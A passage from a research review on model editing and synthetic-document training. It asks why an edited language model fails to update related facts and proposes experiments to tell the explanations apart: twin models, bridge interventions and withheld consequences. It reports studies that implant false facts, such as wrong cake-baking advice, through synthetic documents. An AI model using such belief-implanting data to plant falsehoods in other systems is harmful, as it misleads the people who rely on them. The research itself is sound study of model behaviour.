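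The graft might work because it connects with pretrained knowledge that both versions share, but separate associations could survive the addition just as well. The graft's success therefore doesn't show whether the fact is integrated.

After grafting, a model can also believe what the documents say but act on it less than it would after direct training. In Llama 3.3 70B, belief in the documents' invented entities was slightly higher after grafting (97.8 percent) than after direct training (94.8 percent). But the model showed the habits that the documents described much less strongly, scoring 42.5 out of 100 after grafting and 74.6 after direct training. With no document training, it scored 27.2. A test of only whether the model accepts the documents' claims would have missed most of the difference between grafting and direct training.

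## Experiments that would separate the explanations

We can only call something a ripple failure if we know what the model should believe after the edit. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, which raised the problem of many possible worlds, Hase and colleagues argue that researchers often don't know this.

### What should the model believe?

The paper lists twelve open problems, some of which concern the goal of editing. The implications of new evidence depend on one's other beliefs, so an edited model may give an odd answer because of an odd background belief rather than a bad edit. Other edits have consequences that nobody can list. For example, if the Moon were made of cheese, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions brought back cheese and reported it as rock.

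These difficulties also affect benchmarks. A model that learns that a new species is a vertebrate should revise its estimate of how likely the species is to be venomous, but experts might disagree about how much. Some test sets contain claims too vague to be judged true or false, such as "half of Americans live paycheck to paycheck." Most tests also replace a true fact with a false one, although earlier work found that correcting a model's mistakes is harder.

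A model may not have a single set of beliefs to edit. It learned from text by many people, so it might imitate speakers who disagree, and an edit request doesn't specify whose view should change. Confidence can also mean either the probability a model assigns to an answer or how sure it writes that it is, and an edit may change one without changing the other.

Hase and colleagues conclude that an edit may fail to spread to related facts for at least three reasons. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be bad at keeping its beliefs consistent, or it may reproduce its training text whether or not the result is consistent. Finding that the method is at fault would still not show whether the edit changed only the surface or missed a connection to other knowledge in the model.

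### A Bayesian standard

Hase and colleagues wanted a test with known right answers, so they generated an artificial world using names from Wikidata and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on it from scratch. The world has 100,000 facts and ten relations, paired so that one influences the other. For example, where someone studied affects their likely occupation. Each fact appears in ten sentences of the training text, at least six of which give the main answer.

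The standard is a Bayesian model fitted to the same text. It counts the sentences *n(o)* that name each possible object *o*, and adds one to every count so that nothing starts out impossible:

*p(o) = (1 + n(o)) / (sum of 1 + n over all objects)*

For an occupation, it averages over the schools the person may have attended:

*p(job) = sum over schools of p(job | school) × p(school)*

An edit counts as 1,000 new sentences, or in other test cases as just enough to bring the new object's probability to 95 percent.

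Suppose there are only two schools, and the text places someone at school A eight times and at school B twice. The probability that the person went to school A is 9/12, or 75 percent. If 70 percent of A's graduates and 10 percent of B's are architects, the chance that this person is an architect is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 55 percent. After 1,000 new sentences naming school B, that chance falls to about 11 percent.

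Hase and colleagues edited the transformer by fine-tuning a rank-one change to its MLP layers. The table covers edits that should change the most likely answer to a dependent question, such as what the person's occupation is, and shows the percentage of the transformer's answers that matched the Bayesian model's.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90 | 100 |
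| The dependent fact about the same subject | 97 | 1 |
| The same relation for another subject | 91 | 90 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 98 | 98 |

The 1 percent figure may be less decisive than it looks, because the standard behind it is open to question. As the paper describes it, the Bayesian model predicts an occupation from the school alone and gives no special weight to sentences about this person's occupation. That suits the way the artificial text was generated. But in ordinary life, someone who had read ten sentences about a Hollywood producer's career would have good reason not to change their mind about the occupation after learning that the producer went to a different university.

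The transformer's training text stated the occupations, so its high score before the edit doesn't show that it inferred them from schools either. The model was also incoherent before the edit, because the probabilities it gave a statement and its negation should add up to 1 but were off by 0.22 on average. After the edit, the average error was 0.23. All three accounts can therefore explain the result. To separate them, we would need to know whether the unedited model can infer an occupation that its training text leaves out.

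### Twin models that differ in one fact

Researchers could train twin models on two versions of a corpus, one that places the Eiffel Tower in Paris throughout and one that places it in Rome. The Rome twin would show what a model is like when it learns the new fact from the beginning. Where the corpus states a consequence, such as the language the ticket sellers speak, each version would give the answer that fits its city. Both versions would leave out certain other consequences, such as the tower's country.

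The researchers would train a model on each version, edit the Paris model to place the tower in Rome, and compare it with the Rome twin. The accounts differ on the consequences that both versions leave out:

- **Isolated facts:** the Rome twin can't name the tower's country either, so the edited model does no worse than a model that always had the fact.
- **Surface edit:** the twin answers "Italy" but the edited model doesn't. Methods that bring back old answers recover "Paris" from the edited model and not from the twin.
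- **Missed connection:** the twin answers "Italy" because it represents Rome when it reads "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands". The edited model lacks that representation, and inserting its own state for Rome closes most of the gap.

Comparing an edited model with one twin isn't enough, because training is noisy. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught nine small models invented facts, tried to remove some of them, and compared the results with reference models that had never seen those facts. When they rebuilt a reference model from independent training runs, its loss on a reworded fact typically varied by up to 0.93 nats, a factor of about 2.5 in the answer's probability. A difference smaller than that between an edited model and a single twin could be due to chance.

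The comparison should also include wordings that the edit didn't use. Some models in Yang and Yeung's study closely matched the reference on the wordings used in training but still held the facts they were supposed to have lost. In new wordings, their loss on these facts averaged 2.82 nats below the level for facts the model had never learned, equivalent to about 17 times the probability.

The Rome corpus must be consistent, because Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* that contradictions among made-up training texts pull the weights in conflicting directions. It must also give the model practice in using cities as the middle step in a chain of facts. The small transformers in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* failed many two-hop questions even without an edit, and a twin with that weakness would make the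 isolated-facts account look right regardless of how larger models behave.

Parts of this design already exist. Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on synthetic documents, gave it assistant training, and used it as a reference for models given the documents later. On several measures of coherence, grafting came closer to the reference than training the chat model directly. Nishi and colleagues edited models trained on an invented world, but measured the damage by comparing each model with itself before the edit. *LMEnt* (2025) could support a larger test because it provides models whose training passages about any given entity can be retrieved, so researchers could rewrite all of those passages. Searches up to early December 2026 found no study that compared an edited model with a twin trained on the new fact.

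### Replacing the bridge and suppressing the old object

Twins are expensive for large models. A cheaper design works on an existing model and tests whether the wrong bridge, the surviving old object, or both cause the failure:

1. Collect two-hop questions for which the unedited model knows both facts. Keep those it answers correctly without writing out the steps, and check that it uses the bridge. If replacing its representation of Paris with one of Madrid changes "France" to "Spain", it does.
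2. Check, with other buildings in Rome, that the model can also take the second step from the *new* bridge.
3. Edit the first fact, and confirm that the model states it in several wordings.
4. Ask each two-hop question under four conditions: with no intervention, with the new bridge representation inserted, with the old object's signal suppressed, and with both.

To test for suppression, researchers could switch off the late attention heads that Xie and colleagues linked to the old answer. They should also switch off the same number of random heads, and check that the model can still answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France. In the bridge test, the controls are the old entity and an unrelated one.

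Shi has already run the bridge half of this design, with those two controls. On the chains that the unedited models combined correctly with their original facts, fine-tuned models answered 35 to 37 percent after the edit, compared with 60 to 66 percent for AlphaEdit and 68 to 81 percent for LEGIBLE. So fine-tuning fails even on many chains where the model had shown it could answer. But this selection tests only the old bridge, not the new one, and it doesn't rule out answers reached by a direct association. When Shi swapped the subject for one with a different bridge, Qwen2.5-7B still gave the original answer to 7.9 percent of questions.

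Xie and colleagues suppressed the old object but tested the model only on the edited question. Testing the two interventions separately and together would show whether they repair the same failures.

#### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose researchers start with 1,000 chains whose facts the model knows separately. Shi's models combined the facts in about half of their chains, and lost 40 to 48 percent of those answers when they could not attend to the bridge. If both figures held for these chains, about 200 to 240 would pass the first step, so the example uses 220 for a connected model.

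**Every number in this table is invented.** The last four columns give the percentage of correct answers after the edit, counting only the chains that passed.

| Pattern | Chains that pass, of 1,000 | No intervention | New bridge inserted | Old object suppressed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts | 40 | 10 | 75 | 10 | 75 |
| Surface edit | 220 | 20 | 30 | 70 | 75 |
| Missed connection | 220 | 20 | 70 | 25 | 75 |
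| Mixed | 220 | 20 | 40 | 35 | 75 |

The isolated-facts and missed-connection rows look much alike after the edit, because inserting the bridge helps in both. The number of chains that pass distinguishes them. If the model knows both facts in 1,000 chains but demonstrably combines them in only 40, most of its knowledge isn't connected in the required way, and the 40 may be cases it happened to be trained on.

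In the surface-edit row, the model can use the new fact once the old object stops interfering. Removing the old object helps little in the missed-connection row, because the second step still lacks the right input.

In the mixed row, inserting the bridge adds 20 points and suppressing the old object adds 15. If the two effects simply added up, both interventions together would give 55 percent. They give 75, and the extra 20 points are the interaction:

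*75 − 40 − 35 + 20 = 20*

We would expect an interaction if many questions fail unless both the wrong bridge and the late signal for the old object are removed. With 220 chains, the sampling error on a score near 50 percent is about 7 points either way, so an interaction of 5 points could easily be chance.

Each intervention might also work alone, with the combination adding nothing. For example, accuracy might rise to about 70 percent with either one or with both. This would suggest that the old knowledge interferes by keeping Paris at the bridge. The surface-edit and missed-connection accounts would then be two descriptions of the same failure, and no further test of this kind could distinguish them.

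### Training documents with consequences removed

Deleting some of a new fact's consequences from its training documents would show whether the model can derive them. Training two copies of the model makes the test stricter:

1. List the consequences of a new fact and divide them at random into two halves.
2. Generate one set of documents that leaves out the first half and another that leaves out the second.
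3. Look for hidden clues. Another language model answers each withheld question with and without a given document in its prompt, and the researchers discard documents that make the implied answer more likely without stating the fact itself.
4. Train a copy of the model on each set, then ask both copies about every consequence and require an immediate answer.

For each consequence, one copy has been trained on it and the other hasn't, so it doesn't matter if some consequences are easier than others. The copies must answer without writing out steps, because those steps could connect isolated facts. A third copy, trained on the same amount of unrelated text, would show what further training changes by itself.

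The isolated-facts account predicts that only the stated consequences will change, while the missed-connection account predicts that the withheld ones will change too. The surface-edit account predicts that the withheld consequences will change when the new fact doesn't conflict with an older one, as with an event after the model's training cutoff, but not when it contradicts something the model has learned well.

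The documents don't need to look authentic, since Llama 3.3 70B rated Slocum and colleagues' documents on most topics as highly synthetic before training on them.

A LessWrong post, *What happens when you train models on false facts*, comes close to this design. It trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on documents about three false facts, and used a truth probe to measure 20 related beliefs for each fact. For example, one false fact was the discovery of a new dwarf planet, and a related belief was that schools had updated their science curricula. The table shows the average change in the probability of truth, in percentage points. This probability should rise for all the related beliefs.

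| Implanted fact | 3B: the fact | 3B: related beliefs | 8B: the fact | 8B: related beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice on baking cakes | +53 | +27 | +38 | −2 |
| A new dwarf planet | +5 | +5 | +9 | −6 |
| Arithmetic depends on location | +21 | +10 | +54 | +16 |

The change spread in all three cases in the smaller model but in only one of three in the larger. The smaller model's ratings of unrelated statements also changed, so some of the apparent spread may be general disturbance. The post describes no step that removed related claims from the documents, so even real spread could come from the training text. The larger model's results are more informative. They suggest that a fact can gain 38 points while the ratings of its consequences stay the same, although 20 statements per fact is a small sample.

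*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) tests unseen consequences on a larger scale. It uses a method called SYNAPSE to train Llama 3.1 8B on questions about 100 made-up edits. The trained model correctly answered 85 percent of the training questions and 75 percent of unseen questions whose answers the edits should change. This is strong evidence that training can improve answers to questions outside the training set. It would be evidence against the isolated-associations explanation only if the unseen questions used the new object as a bridge to another fact and the model answered them without writing out intermediate steps.

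### Editing a consequence to test its premise

The other designs change a premise and look for its consequences. Memorised consequences are less likely to spoil a test that changes a consequence and checks whether the premise changes too. For example, researchers could edit a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Italy, without mentioning a city, and then ask which city the tower is in.

The right answer again depends on which facts stay fixed, and *EVEDIT*'s deduction anchor can partly determine it. If "Paris is in France" stays true, the tower can no longer be in Paris, but it could be in Rome, Milan or Turin. The test should therefore measure whether "Paris" becomes less likely and Italian cities as a group become more likely.

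Hase and colleagues' Bayesian model would need an extension, because it passes evidence only from premise to consequence. Bayes' rule supplies the other direction:

*p(school | job) = p(job | school) × p(school) / p(job)*

In the example with two schools, school B starts with a probability of 25 percent. Suppose that 60 percent of B's graduates and 5 percent of A's become politicians. If we learn that the person is a politician, the probability of school B rises to 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.0375), or 80 percent.

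An edited model could show a similar shift if it works out the tower's country from its city. Fine-tuning changes whatever weights make "Italy" more likely, which could include those that determine the city the model retrieves. On the missed-connection account, this can happen if the edit reaches the shared representation. On the isolated-facts account, the city should still be Paris. The surface-edit account makes the same prediction, because learning to output "Italy" doesn't change the model's old knowledge.

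A negative result would be hard to interpret, because the model might reliably infer the country from the city but not the city from the country, or the edit might only attach "Italy" to the end of the sentence. A positive result would be much more informative, provided that the change is specific. An edit to Japan should make Japanese cities more likely, and neither edit should change the model's answer about the tower's height. If the model answers the city question with "Italy", the edit has only made that word more likely in other answers.

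Some studies have tested whether models can infer causes from effects, but the models had no old premise to replace. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), a model trained on scattered clues about an unnamed city could identify the city as Paris, without examples in the prompt or written reasoning. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always replies in German, and tested whether they could identify the chatbot from its behaviour. Searches found no study that edited a consequence and then tested whether the old premise changed.

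### Confounds

A model may store a fact more than once, and a direct link from the tower to France can survive an edit to the tower's city. The check on the bridge in the crossed design removes many such cases. Researchers could also train some models from scratch on text that never states the tower's country and others on text that states it often, then make the same edit in each. If failures increase with the number of direct statements, duplicate storage causes at least some of the failures.

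Guessable answers can make an edit look better than it is. Shi found that for 31 of the 213 bridge questions, the answer appeared as a word in the text used for plain fine-tuning, such as a paraphrase asking "which Asian country" someone came from. Without those questions, the score for fine-tuning fell from 30 percent to between 20 and 22 percent. The unedited models' scores hardly changed, at 50 to 53 percent. A test set should exclude such questions and include subjects for which the most common answer is wrong.

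A patch adds information, so its success doesn't show that it repaired an earlier connection. Inserting the bridge also helps unedited models. In a clearer case, Shi taught Qwen3-4B an invented relation, someone's holiday destination, and asked questions that needed a second fact about the place. Inserting the destination's representation in the middle layers raised accuracy from 10 to 80 percent, although the model had no earlier knowledge of these holidays to reconnect. How many chains a model combines *before* the edit is therefore better evidence of how it stores facts than how much a patch helps afterwards.

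Probes can detect traces of training instead of a change in belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied models trained on five false facts, including the cake and Roman concrete examples, and found that their hidden states were biased towards the implanted topic. Using fewer documents or mixing in unrelated text reduced the bias, but also affected how far the models accepted the facts. This makes it hard to remove the trace without changing the belief.

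The LessWrong post shows why the choice of control matters. In the 8-billion-parameter model, training on false facts narrowed the gap between the probe's average ratings of true and false statements by about 15 points, and training on mathematics narrowed it by 13. The post attributes the first result to the falsehoods because training on two sets of ordinary dialogue left the gap almost unchanged. A better control than dialogue is to implant true facts in the same way as the false ones, as Slocum and colleagues did for their adversarial probe.
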